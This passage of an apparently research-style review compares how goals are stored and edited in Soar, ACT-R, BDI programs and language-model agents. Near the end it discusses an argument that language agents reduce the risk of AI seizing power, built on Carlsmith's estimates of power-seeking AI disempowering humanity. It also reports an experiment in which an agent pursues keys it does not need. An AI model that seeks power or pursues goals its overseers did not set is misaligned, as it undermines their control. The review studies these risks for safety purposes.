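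Suppose the delivery robot has one drive to deliver parcels and another to keep its battery charged, each served by a single goal. The gains are 1 and the baselines are 0, and all the numbers are illustrative. A waiting parcel gives the delivery drive a strength of 0.60. The battery is at 30%, a deficit of 0.7, and the charger is close enough to give a stimulus of 0.8, so the battery drive has a strength of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The robot favours the delivery. When the charge has fallen to 20%, the deficit is 0.8 and the battery drive reaches 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the robot favours the charger.

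The two drives are equal at a charge of 25%, where small changes could make the robot turn back and forth in the corridor. Psi deals with this by adding a bonus to the score of the goal the agent is already pursuing. With a bonus of 0.1, the robot would continue its delivery until the charge fell below 12.5%. The bonus works like commitment in a BDI program, except that a strong enough need can always overcome it.

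Changing "room 12" to "room 14" inside the delivery goal should work much as it does in Soar. Replacing the goal of recharging with the goal of delivering is harder, because the next comparison of the drives will put recharging back. To make the change last, the engineer has to alter a drive's settings. Halving the gain on the battery drive would limit the drive's strength to 0.40 with the charger at the same distance. The robot would then ignore the charger while a parcel was waiting, and might run out of power in the corridor. The gain helps determine which outcome the robot pursues, so in that sense this part of its goal can be located. But halving the gain also makes the robot less competent, and only testing would show whether a smaller reduction avoids that.

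### When an instruction has become a rule

An edit can also fail because the system no longer reads the entry. Soar (through chunking) and ACT-R (through production compilation) turn earlier reasoning into new rules, which can skip the memory retrievals that the reasoning involved.

Suppose the robot's long-term memory contains an instruction that Ms Lee's parcels go to room 12. When there is a parcel for her, one rule requests the instruction from memory, and another sets the destination to the room it gives. Compilation can replace these steps with a single rule that sets the destination to room 12 whenever there is a parcel for Ms Lee. She then moves to room 14, and somebody corrects the instruction. An engineer who inspected the memory would find the correct room, but the robot still delivers her parcels to room 12 because the compiled rule doesn't use the instruction.

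This is an inference from how the mechanisms work, but Laird's description of them supports it. When the architecture retrieves an item from long-term memory, the record it keeps for learning contains the cue that prompted the retrieval. The new rule therefore tests for that cue, here the parcel for Ms Lee, and has the answer built in. It does not test whether the cue still retrieves the same answer.

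Goals that are already in working memory are less exposed to this problem. If the agent's reasoning checked the destination, the new rule includes that destination as a condition, so a rule learned on trips to room 12 will not fire when the destination is room 14. The risk is greater for goals and instructions that the agent has to look up, which often include its long-term goals.

The problem would appear sooner in Soar, where one delivery might be enough to cause it, than in ACT-R, which adopts new rules gradually. Soar can forget learned rules, but only those the agent rarely uses, so it would keep a rule for a daily delivery.

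A compiled rule may retain little of its original purpose, as a real example shows. *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation* (Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues, 2021) describes a Soar agent built for a cargo drone that loses contact with its operator. The agent starts a timer and turns back to base if contact has not returned before the timer runs out. For lightly populated areas, the written procedure allowed both a one-minute and an eight-minute timer. The agent learned to use two-minute and four-minute timers as well, and to prefer shorter ones, which reduced the risk of flying over a populated area for more than a minute without contact.

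The rule the agent learned ranks an operator with a two-minute timer above one with a four-minute timer. Those timer lengths are the only facts about the situation in its conditions, which do not include the population below or the goal of regaining contact. Neogi and colleagues interpret the preference as a tendency to check the surroundings more often. That may well describe the drone's behaviour, but the rule would still rank the shorter timer higher if a human operator later decided that waiting for contact mattered more. Other rules could overrule it. Neogi and colleagues did not try changing the goal, so nobody knows what this agent would have done.

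The closest published work on repairing such rules is Laird (1988), *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, which demonstrated a method that corrects an agent's decisions but leaves the faulty long-term knowledge in place. For example, the delivery robot might learn an additional rule that rejects room 12 for Ms Lee's parcels, while the old rule continues to propose it. To learn this, the robot needs some way of noticing that room 12 is wrong. The method was also designed for incorrect knowledge, whereas the robot's rule was correct until Ms Lee moved. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers edited an instruction after an agent had compiled it and measured how long the old behaviour lasted.

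### Utilities learned for an earlier goal

Learned utilities can make a program keep pursuing an old goal in a similar way. Suppose the robot runs on ACT-R and has two rules that apply at the door of room 12. One makes it turn in and has a utility of 6 after many successful deliveries. The other makes it drive on towards room 14 and has a utility of 2. Neither rule tests the destination. When the destination changes to room 14, turning in no longer brings a reward, and at a learning rate of 0.2 its utility falls by a fifth each time, to 4.8, 3.8, 3.1, 2.5 and then just below 2. Ignoring noise, the robot turns into the wrong room five times before it tries driving on, even though the goal buffer contains the right room throughout. The programmer could avoid this by making both rules test the destination.

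In Soar, a rule that rejects the wrong door would override any amount of past reward. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) similarly combine fixed and learned preferences in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*. Their Soar agent decides when to warn the pilot of a small aircraft about a position sensor's errors. It never warns about errors in the normal range and always warns about those in the safety-critical range. For the two levels in between, it learns whether to warn from a reward of +1 when its choice matches a simulated pilot's preference and −1 when it does not. The pilot therefore still gets critical warnings, even if the pilot dislikes frequent alarms.

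Ganeriwala and colleagues conclude that the agent learned the pilot's preferences, but some of the scores they report contradict the preferences they list. The pilot they describe wants low-level warnings about the laser sensor and none about the inertial sensor. The agent's display shows scores for low-level warnings of −1.00 for the laser sensor and 0.95 for the inertial sensor. The list and the scores may come from different runs.

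### What model checkers have verified

Running a program a few times may not reveal a stale rule or an unsuitable utility. A model checker instead takes a formal description of a system, explores every state the system can reach, and determines whether a stated property always holds. If the property fails, the checker produces a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

For the delivery robot, an engineer could write the effect of a goal edit as a property:

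G (destination = 14 → F (at room 14 or destination ≠ 14))

G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". The property requires that whenever the destination is room 14, the robot eventually gets there unless someone changes the destination. Further properties could require that it never hits anyone and never runs out of power on the way. If all these properties held, the destination would be a controllable goal, at least in the formal description.

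Researchers have so far applied model checking to other properties of Soar and ACT-R agents. In the abstract of their 2026 paper, Ganeriwala and colleagues describe translating models to verify that they complete their tasks and stop, but they report in the analysis section that they did not carry out automated verification. They translated three toy models by hand into the language of the nuXmv model checker. The models were the hungry and thirsty agent, a test of memory for sentences and a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs. The researchers left out random retrieval and activation, as well as chunking and utility learning, which are among the mechanisms that could separate an agent's behaviour from its stored goal.

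In an earlier project, reported in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues wrote a program that automatically translates Soar rules into nuXmv. They used it to check a Soar copilot for an air taxi, running 50 queries about two emergencies (an unreliable sensor and an aborted landing). These queries, along with simulations and a separate model of how the pilot and copilot interact, exposed several errors. In one, the agent never reset its "abort landing" entry to "no" after dealing with an aborted landing, so the instruction remained after it was no longer needed. BDI programs check for completed intentions to prevent this kind of error. In another, the agent could recommend switching to a different sensor without checking that the new one was reliable.

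The project also showed that checks can mislead. An incorrect variable type in the translation caused properties to pass when they should have failed. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues left out the description of how the aircraft flies, the checker reported failures that could not happen, such as the aircraft staying on the ground at full throttle. The copilot did not learn, and they left learning for later work.

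In *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models*, Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski (2019) represented ACT-R as a network of simple machines with clocks. Their checker took 146 milliseconds to establish that a published model of spatial reasoning, with about 40 rules, could never get stuck before finishing its task. Checking a model that adds numbers by counting, with 1,000 facts in memory and 999 steps, took about four minutes. They translated the rules by hand and assumed perfect memory.

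When several rules matched, their checker ignored utilities and tried every one. This makes some of the results stronger, because utilities only select among matching rules. If something can never happen whichever rule fires, changing the utilities cannot make it happen. Adding new rules might, because a compiled rule may do something that none of the original rules could do in a single step.

Neogi and colleagues did include learned rules in their check of the cargo drone. Using an automatic translation into another model checker, Uppaal, they verified that the agent resolved ties between operators by choosing the best solution it had learned. Each run took about 21 seconds. Their result covers the rules that the drone had learned by then. In *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues propose that an agent learn offline and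 that researchers verify the new rules before a working agent receives them. This keeps unchecked rules out of use, but the working agent has to wait for the check before it can use anything new.

The assistant that learns when to warn a pilot does not follow this procedure. Ganeriwala and colleagues (2025) modelled the messages between the pilot and the agent, but not how the pilot's answers change what the agent does. Their check still found that if the pilot did not respond to a warning, the modelled system could keep using an unreliable sensor when a reliable one was available. The agent they built can switch sensors by itself after five seconds without a response, if the error is within a safety threshold. With a delivery robot that learns as it works, the engineer would have to deal with the changes they left out, and check the property about room 14 again each time the robot compiled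 a new rule.

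## Language agents: a language model with memory, tools and a control loop

Soar agents and BDI programs act on rules and plans that people wrote or that the program derived from earlier ones. A language agent gets most of its know-how from a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of text how a passage is likely to continue. The model keeps nothing between calls, so a program around it stores what has happened and chooses what goes into the next prompt (the text the model receives). The program also carries out the actions the model proposes. The goal is usually ordinary text that the program copies into the prompt.

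### Four memories and a cycle

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework called CoALA that describes these programs in terms borrowed largely from Soar. An agent can have four kinds of memory.

| Memory | What it holds | Example from a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Whatever the current cycle needs, including active goals | The destination is room 14, and the corridor is blocked |
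| Episodic | Records of past events | Yesterday's delivery failed |
| Semantic | Facts about the world and the agent | Ms Lee works in room 14 |
| Procedural | The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the program's code | How to word a request, and how to call the lift |

Working memory lasts from one call to the next, and the program builds each prompt by inserting some of that memory into a template. If the template leaves out the destination, the model never receives it, even though the entry in working memory is correct.

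An agent's external actions affect the world outside it, for example by moving a robot or using a website. Its internal actions affect only its own memories. Retrieval copies something from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the model to add new conclusions to working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory.

Suppose the delivery robot finds a trolley blocking the corridor. One CoALA cycle would run as follows.

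1. Propose: the model suggests waiting, taking another route or asking someone to move the trolley.
2. Evaluate: the program scores each suggestion with a fixed rule, a learned value function or another call to the model.
3. Select: the program takes the best suggestion, or rejects them all and asks for more.
4. Execute: the robot asks a passer-by for help, and the reply goes into working memory.

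The agent can retrieve memories and reason as often as it needs to before it executes anything. Many agents skip some of these steps. ReAct, one of the simplest, writes out some reasoning and then a single action, with no evaluation. SayCan, which controls a kitchen robot, doesn't need to propose actions because it has a fixed list of 551 skills. It scores each skill by combining the language model's estimate of its usefulness with a learned estimate of whether the robot can currently do it. Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, writes code for new skills and saves the code that works.

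Voyager therefore adds to its own procedural memory. Sumers and colleagues consider this much riskier than storing facts or events, because new code can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. In 2023 they knew of no language agent that rewrote its own procedure for making decisions.

### Language models as production systems

Production systems began as rules for rewriting strings of symbols. The rule XYZ → XWZ, for instance, replaces Y with W wherever Y stands between X and Z. Sumers and colleagues point out that a language model also turns one string into another. If X is the prompt and Y is a continuation, the model applies the production

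X → XY

The model gives each possible continuation Y of a text X a probability, P(Y | X), and the program draws one at random according to these probabilities. The model therefore supplies both the productions and a ranking of them, which a Soar programmer has to write as rules.

The analogy also covers common ways of prompting a model. Let Q be a question, A an answer, O a passage that the program has looked up and C a criticism. Asking directly is written Q → QA. Looking something up first is Q → QO → QOA, and having the model criticise and revise its answer is Q → QA → QAC → QACA. The program that sets this sequence serves as a control structure, which Newell found missing from psychologists' models in 1972.

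The analogy fails when someone wants to inspect or change a production. In a production system, a person can read the rule that sends Ms Lee's parcels to room 12 and delete it, but none of a language model's billions of weights is that rule. The model's output is also partly random, which makes its behaviour harder to analyse and control.

Soar and language agents also differ in how they discover what they don't know. When no Soar rule proposes anything, Soar reaches an impasse, which starts a search for more knowledge. A language model produces a continuation for any prompt, even one about a building it has no information on, so the surrounding program gets no impasse and needs another way to detect that knowledge is missing.

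### Scoring memories in Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) describes one of the best-known language agents. A simulated town called Smallville had 25 characters, all run by the model behind an early version of ChatGPT. Each character began with a paragraph about their job and relationships. The program then recorded everything the character observed as sentences in a list called the memory stream.

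The stream soon became too long for a prompt, so the program scored every memory and used the highest-scoring ones that fitted:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of hours since the agent last retrieved the memory, so it halves in just under six days. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory is new. For example, it gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone out on a date. To measure relevance, the program turns the memory and the current query into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meanings, and calculates how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. It then rescales each measure so that its lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and its highest 1.

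Suppose the delivery robot uses this scheme to find out where Ms Lee's parcel goes. In its stream, recency runs from 0.5 to 1, importance from 1 to 9 and relevance from 0.1 to 0.9 (the figures are illustrative). The arrows show the rescaling.

| | "Ms Lee's parcels go to room 12" | "Ms Lee has moved to room 14" |
|---|---|---|
| Last retrieved or stored | 1 hour ago | 72 hours ago |
| Recency | 0.995 → 0.99 | 0.697 → 0.39 |
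| Importance | 3 → 0.25 | 5 → 0.50 |
| Relevance | 0.86 → 0.95 | 0.74 → 0.80 |
| Score | 2.19 | 1.69 |

The outdated memory scores higher. To match it, the news of the move would need an importance rating of 9, higher than the rating for asking someone out. Each retrieval also resets a memory's recency, so the old address keeps its advantage as long as the robot keeps looking it up. In practice, both sentences would probably fit in the prompt, and the model would have to work out which was current.

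*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) traces this sort of problem to CoALA, which distinguishes facts from experiences but gives no separate rules for how long to keep each. An experience can reasonably fade, but a fact such as Ms Lee's room should stay until a newer fact replaces it. Park and colleagues' formula treats both alike, and according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based agent memory systems still score memories this way.

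### Reflection and planning

Raw observations were not enough for some questions. When Park and colleagues asked a student called Klaus whom he would choose to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed but barely knew. They therefore added reflection. Whenever the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program gave the model the latest 100 memories and asked which questions those memories could answer. It then retrieved memories relevant to those questions, had the model draw conclusions from them, and added the conclusions to the memory stream. Klaus's reflections included his passion for research, and he then chose Maria, who shared it.

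Characters also needed plans, because without one Klaus ate lunch at 12, again at 12.30 and again at 1. The program has the model outline each day in five to eight parts, then break these into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. It stores the plan in the memory stream. At every step the model decides whether the character should continue or react to something new. If the character reacts, the program rewrites the rest of the plan. The model judges this afresh each time, whereas a BDI program has stated conditions for dropping an intention.

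An experimenter can give a character a goal by speaking as its "inner voice". When told to run for mayor, a shopkeeper called John decided to run and told his family. Characters can also pick up goals from each other. Park and colleagues gave one character, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited guests and decorated the café. Twelve others heard about the party, and five came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they were busy. The other four told the experimenters they were interested, but had made no plan to go.

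To test the design, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters and had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. The full design scored 29.9. It scored 26.9 without reflection, 25.6 without reflection or planning, and 21.2 without any of the memory stream. Answers written by people playing the characters scored 23.0. Each part made the characters more convincing, but these ratings don't measure how well the characters get things done.

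### Which older mechanisms have returned

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* compares ten older architectures with eight general frameworks for building agents and 42 more specialised systems, as they stood in July 2026. The review grades mechanisms by what they do in a running program. A record labelled "intention" gets a low grade if nothing in the program acts on it. A mechanism gets the top grade only if the results change how it works in future.

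| Older mechanism | What language agents have | What the review found missing |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R's activation and utility | Controllers that learn from results what to store, retrieve and discard | One rule connecting a memory's accessibility, its retrieval time and its value for the next action |
| Soar's impasses and chunking | Programs that classify errors, undo steps or learn from failures | One system that turns a particular kind of failure into a protected substate and then a reusable rule |
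| BDI's commitment | Explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and checks for departures from a plan | A full set of conditions for continuing, reconsidering, delegating, suspending and abandoning an intention |
| Sigma's handling of uncertainty | Agents that ask for help or stop when unsure | One estimate of uncertainty that carries through memory, planning and action |

The language agents have most of the separate pieces, but often in different programs. For example, PALADIN identifies the type of a tool's error and looks up a remedy, while Shepherd can return an agent to an earlier state. In Soar, one mechanism does both and also saves the solution.

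The review dropped one gap from its original list because a system called GraSP had already filled it. GraSP chooses stored skills partly by how well they have worked before, checks conditions before and after each step, and attempts limited repairs. If the repairs fail, it makes a new plan. Other systems, including ADAS and AFlow, now use test results to redesign an agent's workflow, which is a step towards the self-modification that Sumers and colleagues could not find in 2023. However, they do this between runs and don't replace a failing planner during a task.

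These grades are provisional, because a single person assigned them. The review also makes no claim that the missing mechanisms would improve performance.

### A planner made of six modules

A language model can often do each part of a planning task separately but fail to combine them. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) gives the example of a model that plans a route between two unconnected rooms, even though it correctly says they are not connected when asked. The paper's Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) divides the work among six modules, each a language model with its own instructions and a few examples.

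The Task Decomposer sets a subgoal, and the Actor proposes moves towards it. The Monitor checks each move against the rules and returns illegal ones with an explanation. The Predictor predicts the result of each legal move, and the Evaluator estimates how many steps would then remain. The Orchestrator decides when the agent has reached the subgoal. MAP uses a lot of computation because it makes six predictions and four evaluations to choose one move when it looks two moves ahead with two options each time.

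*A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, the version published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, relates MAP's modules to processes in particular regions of the human brain, though the test results don't depend on that comparison. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, MAP solved nearly seven times as many three-disk problems as GPT-4 when GPT-4 was asked directly. When Mondal and colleagues removed the Monitor, 31% of the proposed moves were illegal, compared with none when they removed other modules.

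MAP was also tested on two sets of planning problems. "Logistics" involves moving goods by truck and aeroplane, and "mystery blocks" is a block-stacking task with misleading names for the objects and actions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method, all using GPT-4 | Logistics | Mystery blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 7 | 0.2 |
| Given worked examples | 12 | 7.8 |
| Several copies debating | 16.2 | 7.3 |
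| Given examples with the reasoning written out | 17 | 10.6 |
| MAP, without looking ahead | 24 | 27.4 |

Several copies of the model with the same job did little better than one copy with worked examples, and slightly worse on the mystery blocks. Giving the copies different jobs helped much more. MAP's advantage was small on everyday questions that need several steps of reasoning, where it got 87.7% right, compared with 84.7% for a single model that wrote out its reasoning.

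In one test, Mondal and colleagues changed the planner's goal by describing a set of connected rooms with two rewards, then changing the values of the rewards. MAP did better than GPT-4 asked directly but only about as well as the other methods, and the researchers list this among the tasks where it still fell short. Dividing the planner into modules helped it avoid illegal moves much more than it helped with responding to new reward values.

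### When a team of agents helps

MAP's modules depend on one another so closely that Sumers and colleagues would count them as one agent. In a team of agents, each has its own memory and can do useful work separately. Usually, a lead agent divides up the task, sends the pieces to subagents and combines their results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its own research system of this kind in 2025. The lead agent saves its plan to memory and gives each subagent a question to investigate, and the subagents search in parallel. Anthropic reported that such a team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

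Whether a team of agents is worth the expense depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a final step joins their answers. A centralised team has a lead agent, a decentralised team holds rounds of discussion, and a hybrid team has both a lead agent and some direct discussion. All had the same tools and total computing budget, so each team member had less computing to use than the single agent.

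| Task | Best team compared with a single agent | Lowest reported team result |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Searching the web | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Commands in a computer terminal | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
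| Crafting items in Minecraft | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, the score rose from 0.349 for a single agent to 0.631 for a centralised team. The single agent went through news and company filings one at a time and didn't cover enough of them, while subagents could examine different sources at the same time.

Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps in sequence: look up the recipe, put the stone in the grid and craft the wall. The teams still divided the task among three agents. One researched a recipe that any agent could look up instantly, another checked an inventory that all of them could see, and only the third did necessary work. Their messages to each other used computing that a single agent would have spent on the task.

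This is the integration problem again. A single agent has the whole history of the task in one place, but members of a team have to compress what they know into messages, which lose some of it. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that earlier studies also attributed the limits of large teams to redundant work and a lack of diversity among the agents.

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. There were exceptions. On the office tasks, the single agent scored 62.9% and a decentralised team still improved on it. Their formula explains only 37% of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicts the best kind of team in 87% of new cases. They also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but these figures estimate extra work from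 the agents' transcripts. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, because each configuration attempted only 20 software problems and 20 terminal tasks. The equal budgets make the comparison fair in one respect, but also artificial, because a company may use a team to spend more computing on a problem than one agent can use. The study doesn't test that case.

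The results for MAP and the Minecraft teams seem to conflict, since both tasks involve planning, but MAP kept the task whole, divided the thinking behind each move, and had no fixed budget. It also started from GPT-4, which solved almost none of the mystery-block problems when asked directly. The single agents in Kim and colleagues' study already completed more than half of the Minecraft tasks, so there was more performance to lose by dividing the work.

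### Sutton's argument against built-in structure

In 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published the essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but later holds back progress. In the long run, he wrote, the methods that work best are general ones that improve with more computing power, mainly search and learning. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

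If Sutton is right, most of the structure around a language model will be temporary. Sumers and colleagues describe how much of it newer models have already made unnecessary. An agent built on GPT-2 needed separate training to produce actions, while GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 began to check its own work more reliably. They imagine a later model that keeps its whole history in one long prompt and runs the entire decision cycle there, and a still later one that does all of this inside the network.

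Agents with very little structure do well. In 2025 the SWE-bench researchers released mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and no tool except the command line. With Claude Sonnet 4, it solved about 65% of the problems in the coding test SWE-bench Verified. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that every kind of team of agents did worse than a single agent on the same set of problems.

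Rodney Brooks, who built the layered robots, replied to Sutton within days. He pointed out that successful image-recognition networks contained a good deal of human design. They apply the same feature detectors at every position in a picture, so they don't have to learn to recognise a cat on the left separately from a cat on the right. On this argument, researchers still build human design into their systems, but they build in different things than before.

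Sumers and colleagues take a position between the two. They recommend using code sparingly, for general procedures that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as searching through possible plans. Sutton would have little reason to object, because search is one of the general methods he favours. MAP contains some structure of this kind and some that looks more vulnerable to his argument. Mondal and colleagues gave it a written strategy for solving the Tower of Hanoi, which is the sort of human insight Sutton warned about. The Monitor is there because GPT-4 proposed illegal moves, so a model that proposed none would not need it.

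Sutton's argument is about performance, but some structure serves a different purpose. Sumers and colleagues describe a shop assistant that can add to its customer records but can only read the stock list and its own code. A larger model without these divisions might sell just as much, but the shopkeeper would no longer know that it couldn't alter the stock list. A separate entry for a robot's destination may also be worth keeping even if it doesn't improve the robot's deliveries, as long as changing the entry changes where the robot goes.

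### Language models that write rules

Soar and ACT-R lost popularity in AI partly because people had to write so many rules by hand. Language models can now write some of them. In *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model* (2024), Feiyu Zhu and Reid Simmons used a model to generate production rules for a simulated kitchen robot. The robot could reuse the rules, and it was more efficient than one that relied on the language model throughout.

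In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026), Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT translate a simple counting model between ACT-R and Soar. The translation has to change how the model works as well as its notation. For instance, Soar's rules for proposing and applying an operator have to become ACT-R rules that name the buffers they read and change, and Soar's automatic responses to impasses have to become explicit steps.

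Across six attempts in each direction, the initial rate of syntax errors was 67% from ACT-R to Soar and 72% from Soar to ACT-R. Neither figure can be checked against individual attempts, and 72% is not a whole number out of six. After two rounds in which experts pointed out mistakes, every translation ran and counted correctly. The study used older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and a very easy task, so it is weak evidence of what current models could do with a large agent.

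In one correction, the experts told ChatGPT that a counting model failed when the count reached 6 and needed a rule for stopping. A stopping rule tests whether the model has reached its goal. The translated model consisted of readable rules, so a person could see that this test was missing, ask for it and run the model again. An engineer could check a generated delivery program in the same way, by looking for any rule that sets a route without testing the current destination.

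## Does a language agent pursue the goal written in its memory?

A language agent's goal is usually written as a sentence in its memory, where anyone with access can read and replace it. In their 2023 paper *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that this makes such agents much safer than systems that learn their goals from reward. Their argument depends on the sentence controlling what the agent does. In later experiments it often did, but the model's training and other text in the prompt can override it.

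### Why a written goal might be safer

Systems that learn from reward can acquire the wrong goal in two ways. In reward misspecification, the engineers reward something slightly different from what they want. One group wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for raising the underside of the red brick. The robot learned to turn the red brick upside down. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the system learns another goal that happens to earn the same reward during training. Researchers trained agents to use keys to open chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When they moved the agents to mazes with plenty of keys and few chests, the agents collected keys they had no use for.

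Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents largely avoid both problems. Their first premise is that a language agent's goals are readable sentences. An engineer can write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and leave the language model to work out a sensible plan, so nobody has to turn the goal into a reward.

The second premise is that the architecture gives those sentences their role. The program passes the stored beliefs and goals to the model, the model writes a plan, and the plan determines the action. If so, a person can find out what the agent is pursuing by reading its memory. The argument only requires the agent to behave as though it had beliefs and desires.

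The third premise concerns the model, and one objection is that a future model could develop goals of its own and use a request to plan a party to promote them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model that its answers drive an agent, and that it has no information about the program around it. It would therefore have no reason to mislead anyone and no information about which answers would promote its goals. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so any plan that lasted beyond one call would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

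They also predict that a language agent with the goal of opening chests, and the information that keys open them, would collect only as many keys as it needed.

### How a 10% risk becomes 0.05%

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), with catastrophic results. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of four statements, each estimated on the assumption that AGI exists and the earlier statements are true. The last two columns give Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's revisions, one with large reductions and one with smaller ones.

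| Statement | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than AGI that may seek it | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
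| **All four** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** |

The first number falls because written goals are easier to get right, and the third because people can read an agent's plans and stop it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini present the figures as illustrations and say that precise probabilities are hard to assign. They do not derive the reductions from data.

The revised figures also include a judgement about how likely people are to build AGI as a language agent. Suppose any other kind of AGI would still carry a 10% risk. Even if language agents were perfectly safe, the overall risk could be as low as 0.05% only if the chance of another design were at most one in 200. For 1.9%, the limit is about one in five. The same limits apply to the chance that stored sentences are a poor guide to behaviour, because the first and third reductions both depend on those sentences and would fail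 together.

### What a stored sentence means

English words in a program's memory need not have their ordinary meanings. Suppose the delivery robot's program adds two to every room number it retrieves. If the memory contains "room 12", the robot goes to room 14. Someone who read the memory but not the code would get the destination wrong.

The two philosophers have answered an objection of this kind. They accept that nobody can interpret an agent's memory without knowing its architecture, but it matters to them that the architecture provides a translation from each stored sentence to the goal it produces. An engineer who finds the line of code that adds two can read the memory correctly and write new goals into it.

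That works when the program translates the sentence. But the language model also interprets the sentence, and no line of code shows how. Its interpretation may vary with the rest of the prompt, so a translation that has worked before could fail when the prompt grows longer, and the only way to find out whether it does is to test the agent.

### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to the prediction about keys. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through grids of walls and open squares. They told it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. At each step the model received the whole grid as text and chose to go up, down, left or right.

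The model navigated easy grids well. Its moves matched a shortest route 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Wall density had an even larger effect, with moves matching 100% of the time on open grids and 66.6% in dense mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring one direction or corner.

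Arghal and colleagues then added keys.

| Layout | Is the key useful? | Runs in which the agent took it | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| The door is gone but the key is still there | No | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short routes, with a key on one | No | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| The same two routes without a key | – | – | 75.5% |

When the door was gone, the prediction held in 83% of runs. Only about one move in 36 was off a shortest route, but three-quarters of those off-route moves went towards the key. Some would have gone that way by chance, since a wrong move in a small grid has few possible directions.

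In the layout with two routes, picking up the key added no steps and did not conflict with the instructions, so the result is evidence of a preference that was not in the instructions. An agent with no preference would take each route about half the time, but Arghal and colleagues do not report how often the agent chose the key's route when the key was absent. The success rates in the last two rows differ by about four runs in a hundred, which could easily be luck.

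They suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the written goal did not always suppress this association. If they are right, a language agent can misgeneralise without being rewarded for collecting keys. Another possible cause is the prompt, which explained at length how keys and doors work, even though some of the grids had no door.

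The study tested one small model on a toy task. Arghal and colleagues ran the model at its lowest reasoning setting because at higher settings it failed to finish reasoning about the hardest grids. Its prompt contained only the instructions and the current state of the grid, with no stored plans or memories, so the agent was much simpler than the characters in Smallville. A stronger model might well ignore the key every time. The study is good evidence that an agent can make this kind of error even when its goal is clearly written, but poor evidence of how often current agents do.

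### What the probes found before and after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues also recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, just before it began to write out its reasoning and again just after it finished. They then trained probes, small separate networks for predicting some fact from those numbers.

One probe was used to reconstruct the grid square by square. It labelled about 75% of squares correctly before the reasoning and about 60% after it. It located walls imprecisely, but even on the largest grids its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two squares from the true ones. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, labelled 39% of squares correctly on grids where the main probe labelled 76%. The activations therefore contained the information, but in a form that a simple readout could not use.

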